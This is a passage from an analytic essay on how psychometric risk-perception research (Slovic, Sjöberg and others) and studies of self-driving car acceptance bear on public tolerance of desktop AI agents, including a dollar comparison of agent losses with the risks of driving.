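Slovic and colleagues report that when they asked lay people to estimate annual deaths, the answers were somewhat like the technical estimates, so ignorance was not the main reason for the difference. But the same people's ratings of risk did not match their own estimates of deaths, so they evidently meant something broader by "risk."

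In *Rating the Risks*, the researchers could predict the risk ratings of League members and students almost perfectly from four things: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings. This matters for officials who rely on expert advice. It also limits what a company can achieve by publishing safety statistics, because a low rate of harm might reassure an expert without changing the qualities that worry everyone else.

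People may also be wrong about those qualities. Someone who dreads an agent because it "reads everything" may not know that it can open only one folder, and accurate information could change their rating. But the information would have to be about access and control, since the number of incidents per million tasks is not what worries them.

### The 2013 replication

Most of this evidence came from small groups of Americans in the 1970s and 1980s. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013. They recruited 83 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The group was more diverse than the League members, but more Democratic than the country as a whole.

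People still ranked the 30 activities in much the same order 35 years later, even though the two studies used very different kinds of participants. The rank correlation with the 1978 results was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. People ranked handguns, nuclear power and smoking among the highest risks, and food colouring and vaccinations among the lowest.

The nine scales again reduced to two factors, dread and unknown risk, which together explained about 60 per cent of the differences in perceived risk between activities. Dread raised perceived risk, as the theory predicts. Better-known hazards also got higher risk ratings, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

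The results for acceptable risk were much weaker. The same two factors explained only about 21 per cent of the differences between activities, and dread had no statistically significant effect. Adding perceived benefit to the calculation did not improve it. Other results had also changed since 1978:

| Result | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of "too risky" | 50% | 26% |
| Judgments of "acceptable" | 40% | 66% |
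| Judgments of "could be riskier" | 10% | 8% |
| Variance in the nine scales explained by two factors | 80% | 84% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with the risk adjustment factor | 0.75 and 0.66 | 0.25 and 0.19 |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with perceived benefit | 0.31 and 0.42 | −0.12 and −0.19 |

Where there are two figures, the first is for people who judged benefits and the second for people who judged risks. None of the four correlations from 2013 was statistically significant. In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the activities they thought most dangerous, but Fox-Glassman and Weber could no longer detect that link in 2013.

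They suggest two reasons why people had become more satisfied in general. The League members may have had unusually high standards, or many of the activities may really have become safer. Smoking rates, for instance, fell from 34 per cent in 1978 to 19 per cent in 2011. The questionnaire's format may also have contributed. The session took about 90 minutes and paid $3, and anyone who answered "acceptable" went straight to the next item without thinking of a number, which gave tired participants a reason to choose that answer.

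Greater satisfaction alone does not explain why the link with perceived risk disappeared, because people could have become more satisfied with everything and still wanted the largest improvements in the riskiest activities. Fox-Glassman and Weber think scientific knowledge may be part of the explanation, since by 2013 people believed that science understood the dangers of nearly all 30 activities well. If so, desktop agents might have more in common with the hazards of 1978, because even their makers are still learning how they fail.

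### Some improbable figures

The 2013 risk adjustment factors for individual activities are hard to believe. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's table, the people who had judged risks wanted skiing to become about 12 times safer. The factor was 1.1 for handguns, which they rated the riskiest item on the list, and 1.0 for smoking. They also said pesticides could be somewhat riskier. A factor of 12 means either that most of the group thought skiing was too risky or that some of them gave very large numbers.

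Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the pattern as real and give handguns as an example of a high risk that people accept. That may be true of handguns, since many Americans oppose restrictions on guns, but it doesn't explain the figure for skiing. A few careless participants are also unlikely to explain it, because the people who had judged benefits gave similar answers, including a factor of about seven for skiing.

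The factors may have been matched to the wrong activities during the analysis. This error would produce the same strange pattern in both groups and remove the link between perceived risk and desired reduction, even if participants had expressed it clearly. Nothing in the paper proves that this happened, and only a check of the original data could settle it.

Such an error would also affect the 21 per cent figure, because the calculation of acceptable risk uses the adjustment factor. It would affect the factor for any single activity too, including motor vehicles. It would not affect the ratings of perceived risk, the two factors from the nine scales, or the overall share of "acceptable" answers. The replication is therefore strong evidence that people's perceptions of risk are stable, but much weaker evidence that those perceptions are no longer connected to the demand for safety.

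### From perceived risk to a forecast of tolerance

The connection matters because political tolerance depends more on the adjustment factor than on perceived risk. The questionnaire defined "too risky" as a level of risk that calls for serious action, such as legislation. Perceived risk helps predict support for new rules only if people want action against the things they consider dangerous.

Squaring the 1978 correlation of 0.75 shows that perceived risk accounts for about 56 per cent of the differences in how much safer people want activities to be. The 2013 correlation of 0.25 gives about 6 per cent. If a survey found that people thought desktop agents were as risky as motorcycles, we could use the 1978 results to make a reasonable guess at how much improvement they would demand, but we could hardly guess at all from the 2013 results.

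People may see an activity as risky without wanting stricter regulation. They may consider mountain climbing very dangerous but think that climbers should decide for themselves. They may also think that a risk is as low as anyone can reasonably make it, or that a ban would cost too much. Similarly, someone who uses an agent might rate it as risky but oppose any law that made it ask for permission more often, because they value the time it saves.

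These correlations compare the average ratings of different hazards. A forecast about agents also involves whether the people who consider agents riskier than others do are the ones who want them made safer. Slovic and colleagues examined this question for the same 30 activities, using earlier ratings by 95 lay people. Across activities, the correlation between perceived risk and desired risk reduction was 0.81. Among people judging the same activity, it averaged 0.43. It was 0.58 for nuclear power and below 0.20 for only two activities.

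That is reasonable evidence that people who worry more about agents will also want more done about them. The qualities that make individuals worry were harder to identify. Across activities, dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.68, but among people judging the same activity the correlation averaged only 0.19. Dread may therefore explain why the public fears one technology more than another, but not why some people fear a given technology more than others do.

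Some of this weakness comes from the method. Careless answers distort one person's ratings more than an average of 95 people's, and differences between people can't produce a correlation if everyone agrees. Slovic and colleagues describe a study by Gardner and others that deliberately looked for disagreement about nuclear power. Its 367 participants included Sierra Club members, car wash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. Many of the relationships found by comparing hazards appeared again across these participants. A survey about agents would likewise need to include keen OpenClaw users, people who have never heard of it, and people who have received a message from someone else's agent.

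The survey would also have to ask people directly whether agents are too risky and how much safer they should be. Researchers could probably predict from ratings of dread and newness alone whether people will call agents risky, but they would have to assume that those who do also want stricter rules.

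## Critics who put trust, benefits and morality first

Critics who emphasize trust, benefits and morality doubt that most people know enough about a hazard to judge each of its qualities separately. Someone who trusts Anthropic and saves an hour a day with Cowork may not care that the agent is new and works out of sight. A permission prompt won't persuade someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to answer a family member.

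Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, was the most forceful of these critics. He argued that the psychometric studies were less successful than they looked and had missed some of the most important factors.

### The averaging problem

Because the classic studies looked for patterns among average ratings, differences between people cancelled out, and a pattern could look much stronger than it was in anyone's own answers. Suppose three imaginary people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, once for dread and once for risk:

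| | Bicycles | Desktop agents | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | dread 4, risk 3 | dread 3, risk 5 | dread 5, risk 4 |
| Ben | dread 3, risk 4 | dread 5, risk 3 | dread 4, risk 5 |
| Cleo | dread 2, risk 2 | dread 4, risk 4 | dread 6, risk 6 |
| Average | dread 3, risk 3 | dread 4, risk 4 | dread 5, risk 5 |

In the bottom row, dread and perceived risk match exactly, so their correlation is 1 and dread explains all of the variance in perceived risk. Across the nine individual pairs of ratings, the correlation is only 0.5, so dread explains 25 per cent. Only Cleo's ratings follow the same pattern as the averages. For agents alone, the relationship is reversed, since Ben dreads them most and thinks them least risky.

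The problem is common in psychology. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, use the story of a crowd whose average guess of an ox's weight was exactly right. They point out that it is odd to say "people" judged the weight perfectly when the average matched only one person's guess.

Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, reports that the psychometric scales appear to explain 60 per cent or more of the variance in perceived risk when researchers use averages, but about 20 per cent when they use individual answers.

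Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, analysed the same ratings as group averages and as individual answers. The 131 participants, all from Norwich in England, disagreed about both the riskiness of each hazard and its qualities. This is a problem for a map that treats "uncontrollable" as a fixed property of a hazard. Some of the strong correlations between qualities also disappeared in the individual answers. But most of the qualities were still related to perceived risk among individuals. The main exception was how well the people exposed understand the danger, which had a more complicated relationship with perceived risk. The results therefore weaken the map more than they weaken the idea that qualities matter.

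The largest modern data set, the Basel Risk Norms, can't show whether a person who dreads something also considers it risky. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) introduced the norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk. The nine classic scales explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in average perceived risk, but one sample of 1,506 people rated how risky the items were, and another sample of 2,360 people rated them on the nine scales.

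Even for averages, Hussain and colleagues raised the explained variance to 91.0 per cent by adding free associations to the nine scales. They took these from a public collection in which volunteers name the words that a cue word brings to mind. The improvement came largely from the feelings that words evoke and from how common the words are. The two-factor map also fitted this longer list badly, because newness and poor knowledge were related to dread at least as closely as to the second factor.

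Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 entries, but its individual scores appear only in the accompanying data files. Those scores would be a poor guide to public tolerance for agents because the researchers finished collecting ratings in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

### How psychometric researchers reply

The drop from 60 to 20 per cent makes the classic scales look worse than they are, because most of the critics' studies changed two things at once. They stopped averaging ratings, and they compared people instead of hazards. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the effects of these changes, and found that each reduced the explained variance by a similar amount.

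Much of the drop therefore comes from asking why people differ, which the original studies were not designed to explain. A later paper, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), went further and concluded that the usual factors explain individuals' judgments better than researchers had thought.

Some of the unexplained 80 per cent comes from careless or inconsistent answers, which would limit any rival predictor too, so trust or morality need not account for all of it.

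The right analysis depends on the forecast. A legislator can reasonably use averages to predict whether the public will worry more about agents than about spreadsheets, but a company can't use them to predict which people will connect a bank account to an agent.

### Trust in the people who manage the risk

Hardly any user can check how well Claude resists prompt injection, but users can rely on trust instead. In 1999 the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist proposed a model of attitudes to gene technology in which people who trust the companies and scientists involved see more benefit and less risk, and accept or reject the technology based on those perceptions. *Social acceptance of genetic engineering technology* later found much the same pattern. Trust had only a modest direct effect on acceptance and worked mainly by changing how much benefit and risk people perceived.

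Sjöberg disagreed with Siegrist almost as much as with the psychometric researchers. He reported that trust explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in perceived risk in most studies. Siegrist had found a much stronger relationship, but had measured both trust and risk with similar attitude statements. Sjöberg suspected that the shared format had produced much of the correlation, and he reported that his own study confirmed this.

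Sjöberg also gave an example in which trust didn't lead people to accept a risk. Two small Swedish communities voted against further studies for a nuclear waste repository. In interviews afterwards, some residents who didn't want the waste expressed no real distrust of the industry, the experts or the authorities. Sjöberg argued that people can trust the experts and yet doubt that science has all the answers. In a later review, *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he concluded that trust in organisations has a marginal influence compared with trust in science.

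Users could easily have this kind of doubt about agents. A user who thinks OpenClaw's developers are honest and competent may therefore believe them when they call prompt injection unsolved, and improving the developers' reputation would not reduce that user's doubt.

Sjöberg's research on experts suggests another reason a developer's assurances may have limited effect. *Rating the Risks* had found that experts judged risk by annual deaths, but Sjöberg objected that its participants were general risk assessors, who could hardly be experts on 30 different hazards. He found that specialists rated the risks they were responsible for far lower than the public did. Swedish nuclear experts thought nuclear power much safer than the public did, but they were as concerned as the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas. If the same is true of AI developers, they will sincerely rate the risks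 of their own agents lower than everyone else does, and people who notice this will have a reason to discount their assurances.

Surveys about AI provide some evidence that both kinds of trust matter. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults in which concern about AI varied with general trust in science. It also describes earlier research in which people who trusted technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves. That finding is relevant to political tolerance, which most studies of trust don't measure.

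In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their views of AI, and 29 per cent fell into the most alarmed group. People who worried more about AI also rated local driving hazards, such as speeding, as more serious, so some of the worry about AI may reflect a general outlook rather than AI itself. But when people compared AI drivers with human ones, their answers were more closely related to their trust in AI than to their level of concern.

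### Benefits and alternatives

In engineering, more benefit often comes with more risk. Access to a bank account, for example, makes an agent more useful but also lets it do more damage. Yet, as Alhakami and Slovic described in 1994, the more useful people think a technology is, the safer they tend to think it is. The usual explanation is that people judge both usefulness and safety from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. A user who is delighted with an agent's handling of the household bills might then rate it as safer than before, although it now has access to the money.

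The evidence is mixed on whether benefit matters more than risk. In the research on genetic engineering, perceived benefit had the largest effect on acceptance, but Sjöberg (2004), in *Gene Technology in the eyes of the public and experts*, found that risk was just as important as benefit in attitudes to genetically modified food.

Sjöberg thought that people also consider whether they could manage without the technology. In December 1864, a freight train ran into a passenger train at Sandsjö in southern Sweden and killed seven people, only weeks after the line between Stockholm and Malmö had opened. The newspapers discussed the accident for months, but nobody demanded an end to the railways. After the 1979 nuclear accident near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, every option in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power called for phasing it out. Sjöberg's explanation was that nineteenth-century Swedes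 had no good alternative to trains, while many people in 1980 believed electricity could come from other sources.

A psychometric researcher would reply that people dread radiation but not trains, and comparing two accidents can't show which explanation is right. Survey data partly support Sjöberg. When people rated how easily they could replace various technologies, their ratings helped explain their attitudes to most of them, though less than risk or benefit did. They saw no clear substitute for information technology, but plenty for genetic engineering.

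Desktop agents are information technology, but most people could give them up far more easily than they could give up computers. If Sjöberg is right, people would be quicker to demand a ban on agents after a serious accident than a ban on email.

### Moral objections

Sjöberg's most distinctive predictor was the belief that a technology tampers with nature. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* reports two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and one about a disaster like Chernobyl. In both, the belief that nuclear power tampers with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the classic scales did. Once this belief was taken into account, the classic scales added little or no predictive power.

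He also doubted that dread makes people see a technology as risky. They may dread it because they already think it is risky, and a correlation can't show which came first. The same objection applies to his own predictor. Someone who has opposed nuclear power for years will readily agree that it is unnatural, whatever the original reason for their opposition.

A lower accident rate can ease a worry about safety, but it doesn't resolve a moral objection. If people think it is wrong to let software send condolences in their name, they will object even to a flawless message. We can't infer from the nuclear surveys how many people feel this way about agents. "Tampering with nature" hardly describes a program that searches for receipts, so researchers would need to ask about more relevant objections, such as deception or handing over a personal duty.

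### Risk and benefit in judgments of AI

The best data on how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits come from researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in the paper's abstract) and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw 15 statements about AI's future, chosen at random from 71. The statements ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

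The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100 and averaged each person's answers. They then calculated how well a person's views of risk and benefit predicted their overall verdict. Leaving out the constants, the results were:

public: verdict = 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

experts: verdict = 0.623 × benefit − 0.195 × risk

The public gave perceived risk about half the weight of benefit, and experts gave it about a third. Ten extra points of perceived risk lowered the public's verdict by 3.6 points, which about five extra points of benefit would offset. For experts, about three points of benefit would offset the same increase in risk.

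These weights describe differences between people in how positive they are about AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the same German sample to compare the 71 statements with one another, and found that risk had about 70 per cent of the weight of benefit. Risk therefore matters more for predicting which uses of AI the public will welcome than the "half" suggests. The averaging problem also applies here, since risk and benefit explained over 96 per cent of the variance between statements but only 82 per cent between people.

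The inverse correlation between risk and benefit was also much stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). Experts may be better at judging the two separately. But the expert sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts.

The survey's wording probably exaggerates the importance of benefit. Calling a development "useful" is close to calling it "positive", and the public's answers to the two questions correlated at 0.87. Some statements also already contained a judgment, such as the one that AI improves our health. Brauner and colleagues asked how risky each development seemed, but not how much people dreaded it or how well they could control it, so a psychometric researcher could accept every result and still argue that such qualities determine which developments seem risky.

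Two of the 71 statements come close to describing a desktop agent. AI that "supports me as a helper in my tasks" received one of the three most positive ratings (+17.6), while AI that "supervises our private life" received one of the three most negative (−50.6). An agent that reads a whole mailbox to find one receipt fits both descriptions, so how people judge it may depend heavily on which one comes to mind.

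None of these ratings measures tolerance directly. Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring users' tolerance in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, which tested willingness to use AI in two online experiments with 246 and 495 participants. People who viewed an AI application's risks and opportunities more favourably were more willing to use it. Their willingness also depended on whether the application was for medicine, transport, media or psychology, so a good opinion of AI in one setting may not carry over to another.

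### What the critics would expect of agents

If the critics are right, people's tolerance of an agent should depend more on the developer's reputation and the agent's usefulness to them than on the features of the hazard. People could react very differently to two agents with the same access and error rate. A scandal at Anthropic that had nothing to do with Cowork would make people less willing to use Cowork. A new permission prompt would change little unless it made people think better of the company. OpenClaw would be a harder case, because its users have to decide whether to trust its developers, the company behind the model they connect, or the friend who recommended it.

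The expectation is most plausible for users, who usually choose the developer. Bystanders may not know who made the agent, so their tolerance would have to depend on whether they trust the person using it, or whether they think it acceptable for a machine to read and answer their messages. The evidence on self-regulation suggests that citizens who distrust technology companies will want stricter rules even if they find agents useful.

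In 1999 Sjöberg and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about computer risks, and about 66 per cent responded. People saw viruses, online fraud and similar dangers mainly as risks to others, much as they see smoking and drinking. Sjöberg expected them to demand less protection from these risks than from nuclear power, because they believed they could protect themselves. Users of agents may be just as confident, but they have much less reason to be when an agent works overnight than they had with a computer in 1999, which mostly did what its owner told it to do.

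An experiment could test the critics' account against the psychometric one by describing the same agent to different people and changing one detail at a time. The details would be whether a well-regarded or an unknown company made the agent, how much time it saves, and whether it asks before acting. The researchers would then ask people whether they would use it, tolerate a neighbour's use of it, or want stricter rules. If changing the company affected the answers more than changing whether the agent asks first, the result would favour the critics. The opposite result would favour the psychometric researchers, unless people had taken asking first as a sign of a trustworthy company.

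## Does the comparison with cars hold up?

The argument that desktop agents are acceptable because cars are riskier assumes that people accept the risk from cars. Researchers call a risk acceptable if it needs no further reduction. People use cars, but survey participants in the United States, South Korea and China put the acceptable level of road deaths well below the actual level.

### How people rate motor vehicles

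People know that cars are dangerous. In Slovic's 1987 article, members of the League of Women Voters ranked motor vehicles second in risk among 30 activities, and risk experts ranked them first. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50, the sixth highest, and a benefit score of 60, the seventh highest.

Participants also wanted cars to be much safer. Among people who had judged risks, the risk adjustment factor was 7.9, which puts the acceptable level of risk at 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. Among people who had judged benefits, the factor was 4.7 and the acceptable level about 10.5. In both groups, only police work and skiing had higher factors.

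On the nine psychometric scales, motor vehicles came out as a fairly ordinary hazard:

| Quality (meaning of a 7) | Motor vehicles | Average of all 30 activities |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (involuntary) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Timing of harm (delayed) | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge among those exposed (not known) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge in science (not known) | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Control (controllable) | 4.4 | 4.3 |
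| Newness (old) | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Deaths at one time (large numbers) | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Dread (great dread) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Severity (certain to be fatal) | 4.7 | 4.2 |

People dread cars slightly less than the average activity on the list and think everyone understands the danger. They still rate cars as very risky, presumably because they know how many people die on the roads. So even if agents score low on dread, people may not see them as safe if they do a lot of damage.

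The factors of 7.9 and 4.7 are weak evidence by themselves, since the 2013 factors may have been matched to the wrong activities. But Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and bus stations in South Korea and China. Participants read statistics on road deaths, then rated a series of possible risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept".

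The researchers estimated from these ratings that half of the South Koreans would accept about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from ordinary cars, while the actual rate was 8.5. In China, half would accept about 0.2 deaths per 100,000. The World Health Organization's estimate of the actual rate there was 18.8, about 90 times higher.

The Chinese ratio is so large that it may partly reflect how hard it is to judge very small fractions, a problem Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also answered without having to give up a car or pay for a safer road. Still, the Korean result is close to the 2013 American one and doesn't depend on the same data.

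### Why people drive anyway

Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, nearly 1 per cent more than in 2024. A defender of Starr would take this as evidence that they accept the risk, though many have no good alternative. Liu and colleagues reconcile this behaviour with their survey by suggesting that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they need what cars provide.

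People also learn little about the risk of driving by doing it, because they decide about one trip at a time and each trip seems safe. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 9 million chance of involving a death. Over 50 years at 10,000 miles a year, the chance is about 1 in 180.

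Even a large change in the danger of driving is hard to notice. Between 2019 and 2021 the death rate rose by about a quarter, from 1.11 to 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, but the risk on a ten-mile trip was still only about 1 in 7 million. Drivers may also believe that the average doesn't apply to them. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* points out that most people consider themselves above-average drivers, and that a feeling of control can make a risky technology more dangerous.

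Driving is therefore strong evidence that people tolerate cars as users, but weak evidence that they are content with the rules. Officials are not content either. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* announced another fall in deaths, and the agency's administrator promised to keep working "with a sense of urgency" despite near-record low rates. Under the questionnaire's definition, anyone who thought the present level of risk acceptable would see no need for such work.

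The argument's first premise should therefore be that people use cars and want them to be safer. One could conclude from this that people will use an agent that does no more harm than a car, but not that they will oppose stricter rules for agents.

### How much could an agent lose and still be "safer than driving"?

Agents mostly cause losses of money, time and privacy, so comparing these harms with deaths from cars requires a common unit. When US officials decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they put a dollar value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the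 current official figure for analyses with a 2025 base year.

For someone who drives 10,000 miles a year, the calculation is:

expected deaths = 10,000 × 1.10 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00011 a year

value of the risk = 0.00011 × $14,200,000 = $1,562 a year

By this measure, an agent is "safer than driving" if its expected losses are below about $1,560 a year. For a user who gives it 1,000 jobs a year, that is about $1.56 per job.

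Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a year that cost $20 each to fix, and also has a 1 per cent annual chance of leaking a password, which would cost its user $50,000. The expected annual loss is $200 + $500, or $700, so the agent passes. If the chance of a leak is 3 per cent, the expected loss is $1,700 and the agent fails. These figures are invented, but they show that the result can depend almost entirely on a rare event that most users will never experience.

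The limit also depends on which drivers the comparison uses. In 2025 the death rate per 100 million miles was 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.59 in New Mexico, which gives limits of about $810 and $2,260. NHTSA's newest national rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, would give about $1,450, but the first-half rate is usually lower than the full-year rate.

The limit can rise even when driving gets no safer. In 2014 the death rate was 1.08, slightly lower than in 2025, and the official value of a statistical life was $9.4 million, so the same calculation would have given a limit of only $1,015. Inflation and higher incomes have since raised the limit by about half, but neither makes people more willing to tolerate a stolen password.

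### What the dollar limit leaves out

The calculation counts only road deaths. Including injuries and wrecked cars would raise the estimated harm from driving and so allow an agent larger losses. Most of the other omissions make agents look safer than they are.

One is harm to bystanders. NHTSA counts everyone who dies in a crash, including pedestrians, so the $1,562 covers the risk to other people as well as to the driver. A fair total for an agent would likewise include losses to everyone it affects. If it forwards a friend's medical news to the wrong person, the friend suffers a loss that doesn't appear on the user's bank statement.

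An average also doesn't show whether many users suffer losses at once. Suppose a million people run the same agent, and a single malicious email makes it send $1,000 from each of their accounts in one night. The average loss is still below the limit, but the total is $1 billion. About 100 people die on American roads each day, mostly in separate crashes with separate causes, whereas agents that share a model and a design can all fail for the same reason. A failure that large could become a signal event, which people read as a warning of worse to come.

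The rate at which agents cause harm is unknown. American officials keep a census of fatal crashes, which includes any death within 30 days of a crash on a public road. There is no comparable record for agents, although in principle it would not take much data to test them against the limit. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. If 1,000 people used an agent for a year and none lost $100,000, the yearly chance of such a loss would probably be below 3 in 1,000, and the expected loss from it below $300.

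That reasoning works only if users notice and report every loss, which is unlikely for stolen passwords. It also requires next year to resemble this year, which is a reasonable assumption for road crashes but less so for prompt injection, because attackers look for new methods when the old ones stop working.

Finally, the limit leaves out benefits. A car takes people to work and to hospital, while many of an agent's errands save only a few minutes, so equal losses would not make the two equally worthwhile. For an agent half as useful as a car, Starr's cube rule would reduce the limit to about $195 a year, though Otway and Cohen's reanalysis gives little reason to trust that exact figure.

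### Does hearing the comparison change anyone's mind?

In his 1987 article, Slovic objected to the claim that living near a nuclear power plant for a year is as risky as riding an extra three miles in a car. He thought such statements gave too little attention to important differences between the risks. At the 2025 death rate, the risk of death from driving three miles costs about 47 cents by the method above, so the claim makes the plant's risk sound trivial. But it leaves out that a reactor accident could kill many people at once, and that the neighbours may not have chosen the plant.

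This comparison is a reasonable way to convey how small a risk is. Few people have any feeling for a probability of 3 in 100 million, and a familiar example may help. Slovic's objection applies when a speaker goes further and concludes that anyone who rides in a car has no grounds for opposing the plant.

Some comparisons change how worried people are. Experimenters gave people stories about a hazard that included a test result. One version added an estimate of the risk, another added a comparison with normal background levels, and a third added both the estimate and a chart showing a ladder of risks, comparisons and a recommended level for taking action. The background comparison and the chart were both much better than the estimate alone at raising concern about high risks and lowering it about low ones. Outrage also raised concern substantially.

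This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public, but it doesn't show that comparing agents with cars would reassure people. The chart's normal background level was for the same hazard as the test result, whereas cars and agents are different hazards. The chart also combined several kinds of help. A closer parallel would be telling an agent's users how its error rate compares with other agents' and at what error rate they should switch it off.

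### How safe a self-driving car has to be

Self-driving cars allow a much closer test, because the trip and the possible crash are the same and only the driver is different. If people cared only about the size of the risk and the benefit, a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would be just as acceptable.

In Liu and colleagues' survey, half of the participants judged ordinary cars and half judged self-driving ones. Nobody had to say how many times safer a self-driving car should be. The researchers worked that out by finding the level of risk that the same share of people would accept from each kind of car. If 40 per cent accepted a certain death rate from human drivers but only a quarter of that rate from self-driving cars, then self-driving cars had to be four times as safe. On average, the required multiples were:

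| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The usual summary, that self-driving cars must be "four to five times as safe", refers to deaths. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) had already reported the Chinese result for deaths, based on a survey of the same 499 people, so only the Korean survey is new evidence. For desktop agents, which rarely put anyone's life at risk, the multiple for property damage is probably the best guide.

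The later paper also reports two experiments on why people are stricter with self-driving cars. University students, 292 in China and 273 in South Korea, imagined taking a taxi. Some read that a human would drive it and others that it would drive itself, and both groups read that it was as safe as the average human driver. The students still found the risk less acceptable when the car drove itself. On a scale from 1 to 10, the Chinese students' acceptance of the risk averaged 5.4 for the human driver and 4.7 for the self-driving car. In South Korea the averages were 4.6 and 4.0.

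In both countries, students felt more fear and dread about the self-driving car and trusted it less. Lower trust helped explain why they accepted its risk less readily, but fear and dread did not. In South Korea, the researchers also asked whether participants were willing to ride. Both feelings and trust helped explain their answers, feelings more than trust.

These results give some support to both the psychometric researchers and their critics. Trust mattered more when people judged whether the risk was acceptable, and dread mattered more when they imagined getting into the car. But the evidence for trust has a weakness, because the question was about trust in the car's driving performance, and students who didn't believe the car was as safe as a human driver would have reported low trust. The gap in acceptance was also small, well under one point on the scale.

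In a final experiment, 120 South Korean students read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk as readily as others had accepted the human driver's (4.6 in both cases) and were not significantly less willing to ride, but they still felt more fear. The researchers think this confirms their estimate, but they didn't test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might also have been enough.

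In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Their first study used answers from 1,745 people in a nationally representative survey. Some imagined a self-driving car from Uber or Lyft, and others imagined a human driver from the same companies whose safety record they could see. Only 11 per cent said they would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver. For comparison, a car that is four to five times as safe has 75 to 80 per cent fewer accidents.

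Part of the reason is that people compare the car with themselves. The median respondent thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly demanded more of the self-driving car. The questionnaire inflated these self-ratings somewhat, because respondents couldn't say they were worse than average. But a second study with a different scale also found that people who thought they drove better than the car were less willing to ride in it. Shariff and colleagues then tried to correct people's overconfidence in their own driving, and concluded that the bias was hard to overcome.

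People held human drivers to a strict safety standard too. They preferred a human driver to an equally safe self-driving car, but the difference was statistically significant only for the safest vehicles, those with 75 or 90 per cent fewer accidents than average. Much of the demand for safety therefore seems to come from handing over control, whether to a machine or a stranger.

Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues reply that this policy could backfire, because people judge a crash more harshly when it involves a self-driving car, and early crashes could put them off the technology.

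### Robotaxis on the street

Few of the people in these surveys could have ridden in a self-driving car. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a survey in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves under some conditions but can hand control back to the driver. Similarly, it did not fully capture the views of people who had used such a car. It suggests that acceptance could change substantially with experience, news and accidents.

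Robotaxi passengers have that experience. By spring 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. Its passengers could have called a human driver through another app, so their choice is good evidence that many users tolerate the risk. It is much weaker evidence about pedestrians and other drivers, who encounter the cars whether they want to or not.

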